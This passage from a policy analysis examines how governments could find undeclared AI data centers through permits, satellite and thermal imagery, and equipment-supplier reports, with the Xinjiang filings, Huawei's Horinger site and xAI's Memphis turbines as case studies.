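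These limits affect governments less than researchers, because a government can order local offices to hand over unpublished files and can ask a project company who owns it. But it still has to find the relevant file among thousands of others. With a delivery address from a supplier's report, it would know where to look. This may be the most practical use of such reports at sites that have permits.

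### The Xinjiang filings

Paperwork can reveal a lot about projects abroad. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* recounts Bloomberg's 2025 review of investment documents, tenders and other filings for 39 planned data centers in western China, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. The companies intended to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which US export rules kept out of China. About 70% of the computing capacity, or some 80,500 chips, was to go into one state-owned data center in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. By the rough conversion used above, that cluster would draw at least 80 MW.

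The filings were more specific than most US permits. An analyst can use a US air permit to estimate a site's power and guess at its chips, but these filings named the chips. One company, Nyocor, described 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s in total, starting with 250 servers. People familiar with US government investigations told Bloomberg that they had not known of these projects, so the public filings apparently pointed to clusters that official investigators had missed.

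The documents did not show that the chips existed. The same people doubted that any smuggling network could supply 100,000 restricted chips to one country, and two senior Biden administration officials estimated that China had closer to 25,000. Construction in Yiwu was real, but companies can also file investment plans to impress local officials, who were offering a 20% discount on electricity. Orders for transformers and chillers could have shown whether anyone was paying to power and cool the chips, though they could not have proved that the chips had arrived.

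The companies could be so open because they were breaking American rules, not Chinese ones, and the officials who read the applications wanted the data centers built. A company hiding from its own regulator would have good reason to file nothing or describe the site as something else, and a state running a covert project could exempt it from filing.

Even when records exist, whoever holds them must be willing and legally able to share them. Texas's Senate Bill 6 restricts sharing even within the state. According to a summary of the law by COMPASS (2025), customers may withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details of their duplicate requests, and utilities may pass the disclosures only to the state's utility commission or ERCOT, in confidence. An AI regulator in Washington would need new legal authority to read these disclosures. It would have to ask a foreign government for the equivalent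 records, and that government might itself be hiding the cluster.

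## What satellite imagery shows and misses

Governments and researchers can use satellites to photograph a data center in another country without asking anyone there for records. But an analyst usually has to know roughly where to look, and then has to infer what a building contains from the equipment around it.

### From a place name to an estimate of power

Epoch AI rarely starts by scanning images of open country, but some of its leads name only a city or county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched satellite images of the area and found a large patch of newly cleared land. They then matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they had already studied in Indiana. They have also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident, while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

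An AI data center can look much like a warehouse or factory from above. To tell them apart, Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators along its side, and a substation nearby. These features vary by country. In China, for example, a substation often sits inside a plain rectangular building with only its cables showing.

Free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite, have pixels ten meters wide, which is enough to show when land was cleared and a roof was finished. Analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less to count the fans on a cooling unit.

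The fans matter because a cooling unit's size limits how much heat it can remove. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Analysts then estimate the power of the computing hardware:

*computing power = heat capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

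The overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling plant also has to remove. The model estimated 210.5 MW of heat for the Google building in Omaha, or about 30 MW for each of its seven cooling towers. Each tower has two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI assumes overheads of up to 20% for large cloud companies, so the computing hardware in that building could draw between 175 and 210 MW.

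Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. But where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. However, it tuned the model on the reference data, so errors could be larger at unfamiliar sites.

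Analysts can also misidentify cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

An authority could use estimates from satellite imagery to catch an operator that declares 100 MW and builds 300 MW, but it could not safely accuse one that declares 100 MW and appears to have built 130 MW.

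### How much of the world's AI computing the database covers

Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The September estimate was 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In November 2025 the estimate was roughly 15%, the figure that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

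The 46% is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest. Much of the remaining capacity is probably in ordinary sites that it has not yet studied. The rapid growth in coverage suggests that many sites were easy to find once somebody looked. But Epoch AI relies heavily on public leads, which an operator trying to hide a data center would avoid leaving.

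An entry in the database is also not always a single AI cluster. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* explains that one entry can include buildings up to about 10 km apart, even if no network connects them. Satellite images would not normally show whether the chips in those buildings work on the same computation.

### Checking announcements and permits against images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) tests what a trained analyst can learn from ordinary daylight images. It describes how data halls, substations, generators and cooling equipment look from above, then applies those descriptions to one site under construction and one in operation.

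The site under construction was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. A press release on April 21, 2025 said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel didn't appear to be nearing completion until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it had moved the date for the first phase to December 2026.

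The operating site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. Regulators had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024, but by April 2025 photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. The author argues that satellite images could also have revealed the turbines found by the flight.

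Both examples show that images work well for checking claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists is much less confident about using them to find unknown data centers, because even very large ones can look too generic to identify. At Ajman, an image from May 2024 showed two fenced construction yards five months before Khazna announced the project. An analyst who saw them at the time would have had little reason to link them to a data center rather than, say, the housing development going up next door.

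Searching a large area is also expensive for anyone without their own satellites. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Texas covers about 700,000 square kilometers, so imaging the state once would cost at least $10 million, and analysts would need to buy more images to spot later construction. With a delivery address, they would need images of only a few square kilometers.

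### Huawei's site at Horinger

Analysts can check satellite images of US sites against many permits and company statements. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied Epoch AI's method to a campus in Inner Mongolia, where such records are scarcer. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. They estimated that the four finished buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 MW of computing hardware.

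The images also contained clues that some buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and the blades move in between.

The researchers needed other sources to get from cooling capacity to computing capacity. Huawei's own documents suggested that the campus had servers designed for large AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated log of the construction, the researchers reduced the estimated capacity from 286 MW to about 217 MW to match a report that about 76% of the server racks in the wider district were occupied. About 170 MW of that was running by August 2026. The researchers inferred the chip types from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use.

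The estimate for Horinger was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Because the top of that range is almost four times the bottom, an authority could use the estimate to rank Horinger among the world's data centers, but not to check a declared number of chips.

Horinger was a test of measuring a site, not of finding a hidden one. Land clearing began after an official ceremony, and the local government later published a notice about the completion of one building. Cottier and Bye also searched China's major data center hubs and identified only two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. That is some evidence that large sites in China can be found, at least where people expect data centers.

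### How small a cluster can be before images miss it

Software could search far more images than human analysts can. The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection of data centers as mostly conceptual, but Joshua Clymer published a small classifier in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

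Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the total sample size, so the perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret. If the sample had 30 such sites, for example, finding all of them would still be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%, by the usual 95% standard. The four misses are also weak evidence that the method can't detect small sites, because a classifier that could find half of them would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The largest missed site had a capacity of 3.2 MW, so the results don't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW the method starts to fail.

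The way operators choose cooling equipment strengthens the case for a threshold near 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the equipment that clusters of different sizes typically need with the equipment found on ordinary US commercial buildings.

| Cluster size | Typical cooling equipment | Presence on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 square meters and 3% of smaller ones |
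| 1,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, which have 19% of all floor space |
| 100 H100-equivalents, about 0.1 MW | Small packaged cooling units on a 12-meter container | Packaged units on 43% of buildings, which have 58% of all floor space |

Large cooling towers and water-cooled plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, so an operator with a 1 MW cluster has little reason to install them. The larger cluster is easier to recognize because its tall towers are out of proportion to the small building beside them. Rarity alone doesn't explain the difference, since chillers are about as rare across all commercial buildings as cooling towers are on smaller commercial buildings.

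Operators of larger clusters can also avoid cooling towers. Stargate Abilene, for instance, uses air-cooled chillers. A 300-ton chiller removes roughly 1 MW of heat (one ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW), so a 10 MW cluster would need at least ten. A row of ten would stand out beside a small building but much less on the roof of a large factory.

Some sites far above 10 MW also lack the usual signs. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center building has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. For now, even lawful operators that aren't trying to hide can build large clusters that analysts can't measure by counting fans.

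Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on a single analysis by Clymer. They say that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might reveal smaller sites. Their estimate also assumes that nobody is disguising the cluster, and they do not rule out that a state or company could hide one of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The cooling equipment that analysts look for in satellite imagery depends on how much heat a cluster produces, not how much computing it does. At Horinger, 10 MW of hardware provides about 4,800 H100-equivalents, while at Abilene, which has more efficient Nvidia chips, it provides about 12,000. A country that can get better chips can therefore build a more powerful cluster before its cooling equipment becomes conspicuous.

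### What thermal images add

A daylight image can show that a building is finished, but often not whether anything inside is running. Thermal cameras record infrared radiation, so they can show which equipment is warm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing thermal images from different times of day to look for buildings whose temperature barely changes, because data centers run and cool their chips constantly.

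Thermal images can also contradict an announcement. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by the construction-monitoring company SynMax, describes a 50 MW building at the Vineland data center campus with a reported startup date of October 2025. In March 2026 the building looked complete, with all its rooftop cooling in place, but thermal drone images indicated that it was not operating.

Unlike a drone, a satellite can photograph a site without access to its airspace. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, released one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels 3.5 meters wide. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* that the image shows heat at the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. In March 2026 SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite with the same resolution. That resolution is enough to see which part of a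 site is hot, but a large cooling-tower fan would be only one or two pixels wide, so analysts would still need daylight images to count fans.

The bitcoin mine also illustrates the main limitation of thermal images, which is that they don't show what the computers inside a building are doing. Mining machines, AI chips and smelters all turn electricity into steady heat. A thermal image could still help an analyst reject an empty building or notice a supposed warehouse that gives off 20 MW of heat.

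### What imagery leaves for another source

Images are least useful for identifying who uses a site. Epoch AI has five high-resolution images of Google's Omaha site and a close estimate of one building's cooling capacity, but its *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user. If a site has not been announced and the deed names an unfamiliar company, an analyst might know its power to within a factor of 1.4 without knowing whose chips are inside. An equipment order that named the end user could provide that information.

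Another source could also give earlier warning. Images can't show an equipment order placed before construction starts, and the first images of construction often don't reveal what the building is for. At Horinger, one building was still a shell in February 2025. It had no cooling equipment or backup generators in June 2025, and it was running by August 2026. If its cooling equipment took a year to arrive and was in place by May 2026, when the building was almost complete, Huawei must have ordered it by May 2025. Someone who had seen the order could have estimated the building's eventual load while images still showed little more than walls.

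Satellite images already provide much of the evidence needed to check declarations. They can reveal unpermitted turbines or a site three times its declared size. Supplier records would add most where the equipment is indoors or where the discrepancy is smaller than the error in the cooling model.

Whether satellite imagery misses a site depends on the size and type of building. A new, openly built 100 MW campus would probably attract attention even without supplier reports. Another source could find more unknown sites among clusters below about 10 MW, buildings with no visible cooling, and old industrial sites where heavy equipment looks normal.

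## What supplier reports would reveal, by type of equipment

Supplier reports could help find small clusters and converted industrial sites only if an authority could tell orders for an AI cluster from orders for a factory or hospital. Telling them apart is fairly easy for large gas turbines, which few companies make or buy, but much harder for the small transformers and chillers that a 10 MW cluster needs.

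### The markets for turbines, electrical equipment and chillers

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have taken about 90% of orders for heavy-duty gas turbines since 2015, according to Argus Media. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports backlogs of 116 GW for GE Vernova, 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi, or about 53%, 31% and 16% of the combined total. These shares are approximate because GE Vernova's figure includes reserved factory slots and Mitsubishi's covers only large-frame turbines, the biggest type.

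Buyers of these turbines wait for years. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, put the wait at about three years on an April call (transcript in MarketBeat, *GE Vernova Q1 2026 Earnings Report*, 2026). By July the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). Siemens Energy said in June that it was "booked out" to 2028, according to S&P Global.

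An authority could see most of the market for large turbines by requiring reports from three companies. But data centers don't usually buy the largest models. In Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code*, two experts from the Electric Power Research Institute say that data centers mostly compete with utilities for turbines of 30 to 100 MW. Orders for turbines under 20 MW reached a record in 2025, and gas-burning piston engines are also becoming more popular. Demand for these smaller machines has attracted new manufacturers, so a rule covering only the three big companies would miss much of the equipment that an off-grid AI site is likely to use.

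The wait for large transformers is similar. Power Magazine reported that a survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025 found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the transformers that raise a generator's output to grid voltage. pv magazine USA (May 2026) cited analysts who put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. The wait for high-voltage switchgear is also several years.

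More companies make transformers than large turbines, and many transformer factories are outside the US. Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would provide 80% of US power transformers and 50% of the smaller distribution transformers in 2025. A US reporting law would therefore have to cover importers as well as domestic factories.

Data centers buy a larger share of electrical equipment than of gas turbines. GE Vernova took about $7.1 billion of electrical orders in the first quarter of 2026, and data centers accounted for about $2.4 billion (34%) of them. Most of that was substation equipment. Only about 20% of its contracted gas turbine capacity was explicitly for data centers. Siemens, a separate company from Siemens Energy, reported that orders in its data center business more than doubled in the first nine months of its 2026 fiscal year. Wood Mackenzie expects US data centers' spending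 on electrical equipment to rise from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*). As data centers' share grows, an order for electrical equipment is more likely to be for a data center, but it is weaker evidence of anything unusual because such orders are more common.

Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls, Daikin and others sell large chillers to data centers, but also to hospitals, offices and factories. Cooling systems often take more than a year to arrive. Orders for them can be better evidence of a data center than orders for transformers, since a smelter needs plenty of electricity but little chilled water.

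Some details of an order would point to a data center, though other buyers may ask for the same things.

| Equipment | Details that suggest a data center | Other buyers with similar needs |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Several identical units for a private site, with a spare | Smelters, chemical plants |
| Switchgear | Two complete sets, each able to carry the whole load | Hospitals, chip factories |
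| Turbines and engines | A row of small identical units for a site with no grid connection | Mines, oil and gas fields |
| Chillers | Year-round operation and fairly warm supply water, which suits liquid-cooled chips | Chip factories, some chemical plants |

Sometimes a single manufacturer sees almost the whole project. In early 2026 GE Vernova sold a data center customer its first energy management system, which coordinates the company's equipment with the site's demand. The project also included GE Vernova's gas turbines and substation equipment. A report on that sale would leave little doubt about the site's purpose. Someone hiding a cluster could avoid placing such a revealing order by buying each item from a different company.

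None of these details would distinguish an AI cluster from any other large data center. The units that pass heat from the chips' liquid loop to the building's water would be a better clue, because ordinary servers mostly use air cooling. These units are too small to count as heavy equipment, so an authority that wanted reports on them would have to write a broader law.

### What a cluster would need to order

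Makers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which include current that the equipment must carry but that does no useful work. The power factor is the useful share. A cluster with 100 MW of computing hardware, a 20% overhead for cooling and other uses, and a power factor of 0.95 therefore needs:

*100 MW × 1.2 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 126 MVA*

Two 60 MVA transformers would fall just short, so the operator would buy three, plus a spare. These would lower the voltage from the transmission line, and about 51 smaller transformers of 2.5 MVA each would lower it again for the servers. A 10 MW cluster, which a utility can usually supply at a lower voltage, may need only the smaller kind.

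| | 100 MW of computing | 10 MW of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Total load | 120 MW | 12 MW |
| Transformer capacity needed | 126 MVA | 12.6 MVA |
| Large transformers | Three of 60 MVA, plus a spare | None |
| Ordinary 2.5 MVA transformers | About 51 | Six |
| Generators, if the site is off-grid | Eight 16 MW turbines, plus spares | Five 3 MW gas engines, including one spare |
| 300-ton chillers | About 100, or fewer larger ones | About 10 |

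A law requiring makers to report every transformer rated at 10 MVA or more would cover the four large units at the 100 MW site, which existing sources would normally find anyway. It would miss all six transformers for the 10 MW cluster. It would also miss a 100 MW cluster in a disused smelter whose substation still works, because the operator would need only the 2.5 MVA units.

Lowering the threshold to 2.5 MVA would capture both clusters, but it would also capture many hospitals, factories, shopping centers and apartment towers, which buy the same transformers. An authority could instead set a cumulative threshold, such as 10 MVA delivered to one address within two years. Six units delivered to one address would exceed that threshold, while a hospital that bought two would stay below it.

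But an evader could buy two units from each of three makers, so that each maker sees only 5 MVA. The authority could notice the total only by adding up all three makers' deliveries, so the makers would have to report even small orders. The authority could then look closely only at addresses whose total exceeds the limit. Chiller reports would also help. An address that took six transformers and ten chillers, but that the local permit office listed as a warehouse, would deserve a visit.

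Turbine orders would be easier to review, because makers sell far fewer turbines. GE Vernova shipped 25 gas turbines in the first quarter of 2026. Even with the smaller makers included, an authority could probably review every order for a unit above 5 MW. That would include the eight 16 MW machines in the example, which a threshold of 30 MW per unit would miss.

Any threshold in megawatts or MVA would also weaken over time. If chip performance per watt keeps improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year, a cluster just under the limit three years from now could do about four times as much computing as one just under it today.

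### When an order comes before other records

Long waits for transformers lead buyers to order earlier. Edmonds (2026), in *I help manage one of the world's most constrained supply chains*, writes that many organizations used to buy transformers after settling the main electrical and civil designs. He thinks it is now better to order while the design is still under way. Edmonds manages the North American transformer supply chain for Hitachi Energy, which benefits from early orders, but a wait of two or three years also gives buyers a reason to order early.

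The table below works backward from a hypothetical 100 MW site that starts running in January 2030 and needs its heavy equipment in place six months earlier.

| Date | Event | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Interconnection request | Four-year wait for a grid connection |
| July 2026 | Turbine order, if the site is off-grid | Three-year wait |
| January 2027 | Order for large transformers | 128-week wait |
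| January 2027 | Application for an air permit | One year before construction |
| January 2028 | Groundbreaking | Two years of construction |
| January 2028 | Order for small transformers | 75-week wait |
| July 2028 | Order for chillers | One-year wait |

If the site uses grid power, the interconnection request comes a year before the transformer order, so a supplier report would not be the first sign of the project. A four-year wait is not unusual. Edmonds cites a finding that 44% of data center leaders report longer waits. The transformer order would still help separate serious developers from speculators, as in the Texas audit.

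A supplier report would give the most warning about an off-grid site. The turbine order comes six months before the permit application and 18 months before groundbreaking. Strazik's account suggests the gap is sometimes smaller in practice. He said hiring contractors, getting permits and securing fuel can also take three years, so turbines often aren't what delays a project. In early 2026 many customers chose delivery in 2030 over 2029 for such reasons.

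A developer that converts an existing factory may never file an interconnection request or break ground. Orders for small transformers and chillers could then be the first outside record of the project, 18 to 24 months before the cluster starts. The warning could be shorter now, because small transformers have become easier to get since Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reported a 75-week wait.

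This early warning depends on a shortage that may not last. If the wait for large transformers fell to one year, the developer in the example could order them in July 2028, six months after groundbreaking. A satellite image would then show construction before any supplier filed a report.

Sometimes an operator places no new order for a supplier to report, because it can rent generators, buy used transformers or take over equipment that came with the building. The shortage makes these options more attractive to any buyer in a hurry.

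A new law could also miss equipment ordered before it took effect. GE Vernova (2026) reported 122 GW of gas turbines on order or reserved at the end of September 2026, and expected at least 130 GW by the end of the year. If a law that took effect in 2027 covered only new orders, most of the turbines the company delivered over the next few years would go unreported. To cover those turbines, the law would have to require makers to report their existing backlogs and each delivery as well.

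### Why most orders would lead nowhere

Reserved factory slots are among the largest sources of noise. Of the 100 GW of turbines GE Vernova had under contract in April 2026, 56 GW were reservations rather than firm orders. A developer can reserve a turbine before choosing a site, so a report on the reservation might name a buyer but no location. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* links the rush to secure transformer slots further ahead with delays and cancellations. Counting reservations would give an authority early reports of some projects that never happen, but waiting for firm orders would shorten the warning. The authority could ask for both, and require an update whenever the buyer names or changes the delivery address.

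Some buyers also order equipment to keep in stock. US utilities stockpiled pole-top transformers in 2022 and 2023, according to Wood Mackenzie. Those are much too small for an AI cluster, but distributors and contractors can stockpile larger units in the same way. The maker would then report a delivery to a warehouse, and the equipment could later go to a site the maker didn't know about. To close this gap, the law would have to cover resale, which would add a much larger number of dealers to the limited number of manufacturers.

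Utilities are the most common buyers of large generating equipment. About 80% of GE Vernova's contracted turbine capacity was for traditional customers, and some of it will power data centers through the grid. A report on such an order would identify a power station but not the data centers it serves. Utilities may also own the substation next to a cluster, and the transformer order would then be in the utility's name. This is less of a problem, because the utility already knows its customer.

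A contractor that builds both hospitals and data centers might order the same switchgear for each, so the maker may have to rely on the contractor to identify the end user.

According to Utility Dive, turbine demand during the dot-com boom came from a single sector, whereas data centers, industry, electrification and grid reliability all drive orders now. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) found that three major equipment companies named natural gas liquefaction plants, alongside data centers, as a source of demand. Saudi Arabia has ordered more gas turbines than any country except the United States, according to an executive quoted by S&P Global, and the region is replacing oil-fired power stations.

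Reports on large turbines would include some irrelevant buyers, but few enough that an analyst could look into every one. GE Vernova's 100 GW of contracts, for example, came from almost 90 customers in 24 countries. Buyers of 2.5 MVA transformers are too numerous to check this way.

### What is already public

Outsiders can learn a lot about these markets without a new law. Listed companies publish their backlogs, and some, including GE Vernova and Siemens, report their sales to data centers separately, though rarely by customer or site.

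Order announcements can be far more specific. In November 2026, GE Vernova announced that the developer wpd had ordered four 5.5 MW wind turbines for the Haseloff wind farm in Germany, with delivery from November 2027. That notice contains nearly everything a supplier report would need. But makers and customers publish such notices for publicity, and the owner of a hidden cluster would ask the maker not to announce the order.

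Commercial databases combine announcements with other research. *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* reports that Industrial Info Resources is tracking more than $55 billion worth of projects involving GE Vernova, including more than $15 billion in the United States and Canada. A government could subscribe to such a database immediately, for far less than a reporting program would cost. It should test how many lawful data centers the database misses before asking equipment makers for more information.

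Customs data could cover much of the transformer market because the United States imports so many units. The government already holds the import declarations. Researchers can buy data from US ship manifests, though an importer can ask the customs agency to withhold its name. The manifests don't cover goods that enter by truck or rail, such as transformers from GE Vernova's factories in Mexico.

Even a complete customs record may not show where a transformer ends up. If a foreign maker ships it to its own American subsidiary, the declaration can list the subsidiary as the buyer and a depot as the destination. Equipment that a US factory sells to a US buyer has no customs record. A supplier report would add the final buyer and address in both cases, so an authority that already uses customs data would gain most from reports on domestic sales and on deliveries from importers' depots.

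### What totals and lead times could show

Some analysts hope to detect hidden construction from changes across the equipment market. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, predicted in 2025 that waits for Chinese-made generators, transformers and other data center parts would "lengthen mysteriously". The firm said this would be a sign that China was quietly diverting equipment to its own facilities, according to Perrigo in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

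A longer wait could have several other causes. Gladstone AI expected China to delay parts that US data centers needed after an attack, which would lengthen waits even if China built nothing in secret. Ordinary demand also lengthens waits. Orders for new gas power plants worldwide rose to 130 GW in 2025, the most in 25 years, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power than*.

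The size of the market also limits this method. GE Vernova planned to be producing about 20 GW of gas turbines a year by the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a secret order for 1 GW would take up about 18 days of production and lengthen a three-year wait by less than 2%. The 120 MW needed for the cluster in the earlier example would take about two days. By comparison, the company's contracts grew by 16 GW in the second quarter of 2026 alone, or nearly ten months of production. The figures for Chinese factories will differ, but a covert project would probably have to reach many gigawatts before anyone could distinguish its effect on waiting times from normal changes in demand.

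Suppliers' totals can be more useful for checking whether known sites account for the equipment sold. On GE Vernova's April call, an analyst recalled the company's earlier estimate that it could sell $200 million to $300 million of electrical equipment per gigawatt of data center. At that rate, its $2.4 billion of data center orders would correspond to 8 to 12 GW, or less if it now sells more per gigawatt. Researchers could compare this range with the pipeline of known projects, or with the satellite-based tracking in IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which found that the capacity of data centers built specifically for AI had more than tripled in 18 months.

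Supplier reports would allow the same comparison for a single region. Suppose makers deliver 2,000 MVA of transformers to one region in a year, and the authority can match only 1,200 MVA to known projects. Spare units, utility upgrades and replacements for old equipment could explain some or all of the difference. If they didn't explain all of it, the authority would know roughly how much equipment was unaccounted for and which region to search. It could also ask makers where they plan to ship the orders in their backlogs.

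## Domestic evaders: where a supplier report would matter

A government looking for a hidden cluster inside its own borders can order utilities, permit offices and equipment makers to hand over their records, and it can send inspectors to any suspicious address. The evader is a company or group, so it cannot exempt itself from permits or order a utility to withhold its records. Utility records, permits and satellite imagery work best under these conditions, which leaves fewer clusters for supplier reports to find.

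### xAI's turbines in Memphis

The closest real test is the case of xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded and SpaceX bought in February 2026. xAI announced its data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee, so it was not hiding them, and the dispute over their turbines concerns air pollution, not AI rules. But xAI installed gas turbines before it had air permits for them, so the case shows what other records reveal about a large power supply when no permit is on file.

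xAI announced its first site, Colossus 1, in June 2024. By June 12 it had at least 16 turbines there, according to a letter to Musk from Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas & Water (MLGW), knew roughly how large the site would be. Its chief executive told the city council that xAI could use up to 150 MW at peak times, as the television station WREG reported. MLGW planned to enlarge a nearby substation to 50 MW by August 1, and xAI planned to build a 150 MW one by 2025.

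On August 1, 2024, a county attorney confirmed that the health department held no permit applications for xAI's address. Later that month, Memphis Community Against Pollution and other environmental groups wrote to the department that xAI had at least 18 turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 MW (*xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, 2024). They counted the turbines on satellite images from a commercial subscription. From the edge of the property, they could identify the make and model of four 16 MW turbines, but they could not confirm those of the 14 smaller ones.

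The groups needed the model for their legal argument. They said that any turbine able to burn more than 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour needs a permit, even if it is temporary. A news report, apparently based on a social media user's satellite images, had put the smaller turbines at 2.5 MW each. The groups estimated their fuel use by scaling down from the larger model:

*2.5 MW × 9.7 million Btu per hour per MW ≈ 24 million Btu per hour*

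That is more than twice the limit, so the groups were probably right. But a supplier report would have given them the model and rating without guesswork.

On July 9, 2024, the supplier Solaris Oilfield Infrastructure told investors that it had agreed to acquire a firm whose entire 153 MW fleet of rental turbines was in use (*Solaris Announces Agreement to Acquire Mobile Energy Rentals*, 2024). Most of the firm's assets were under contract to "a leading provider of artificial intelligence computing solutions". If Solaris was measuring "most" in megawatts, one AI company had rented at least 77 MW. The statement didn't include the customer's name or an address, both of which a supplier report would have provided. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) linked Solaris to xAI's turbines more than a year later.

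Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025 xAI had asked MLGW for a second 150 MW. Utility records therefore showed the site's planned growth before aerial photographs captured 35 turbines there at the end of March. xAI had applied in January for a permit covering 15 turbines. (The Federation of American Scientists dates the permit offer to 2024, which doesn't fit the county's records.) The county granted the permit on July 2, 2025, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), more than a year after the first turbines appeared.

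### The second site, in Southaven

For Colossus 2, xAI bought a building in Memphis in March 2025 and put the turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In May, MLGW (2025) was still waiting for a final power request for the building. In a July statement, MLGW (2025) said it was supplying about 0.5 MW there and was not powering the supercomputer. Anyone who had heard xAI's announced plans could infer that the power would come from elsewhere, but without the announcement, half a megawatt at a large industrial building would have looked ordinary.

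Mississippi's environmental regulator heard about the turbines from xAI. The NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) describes emails that the civil rights organization obtained through records requests. On July 25, 2025, xAI told the regulator that it would bring in portable gas turbines, but did not give their number, model or capacity. Four days later, the regulator agreed that the turbines needed no permit if they stayed on trailers and left within 12 months. That same month, MZX Tech, a company affiliated with xAI, applied for a permit for a permanent power plant at the address. The state's permit files therefore identified the site, but not the turbines that were about to arrive.

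The first turbines arrived on August 1. That day Southaven's mayor wrote that the property would probably power xAI's second data center, according to the Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025). Pallone reconstructed the turbine counts from court exhibits. On August 18 xAI's consultant told the regulator that the plan was for 16 turbines, but 18 were on site by August 29. On September 6 the consultant gave the planned total as 17, one fewer than the August 29 count. There were 27 turbines by early January 2026, 57 by May 9 and 60 in June, with a combined capacity of 1,445 MW. Thirty of them arrived within about six and a half weeks.

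An aerial photograph taken on October 31, 2025 showed 18 turbines, nine weeks after the last of them was delivered, and a thermal image from the same day showed at least nine running. A satellite image from February 9, 2026 showed 27. No one could determine from these images how much power the turbines produced. The consultant initially put the capacity of the first 18 at 400.5 MW and later at 354 MW. The 46.5 MW difference could power a cluster of tens of thousands of H100s.

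| Record | Memphis | Southaven |
|---|---|---|
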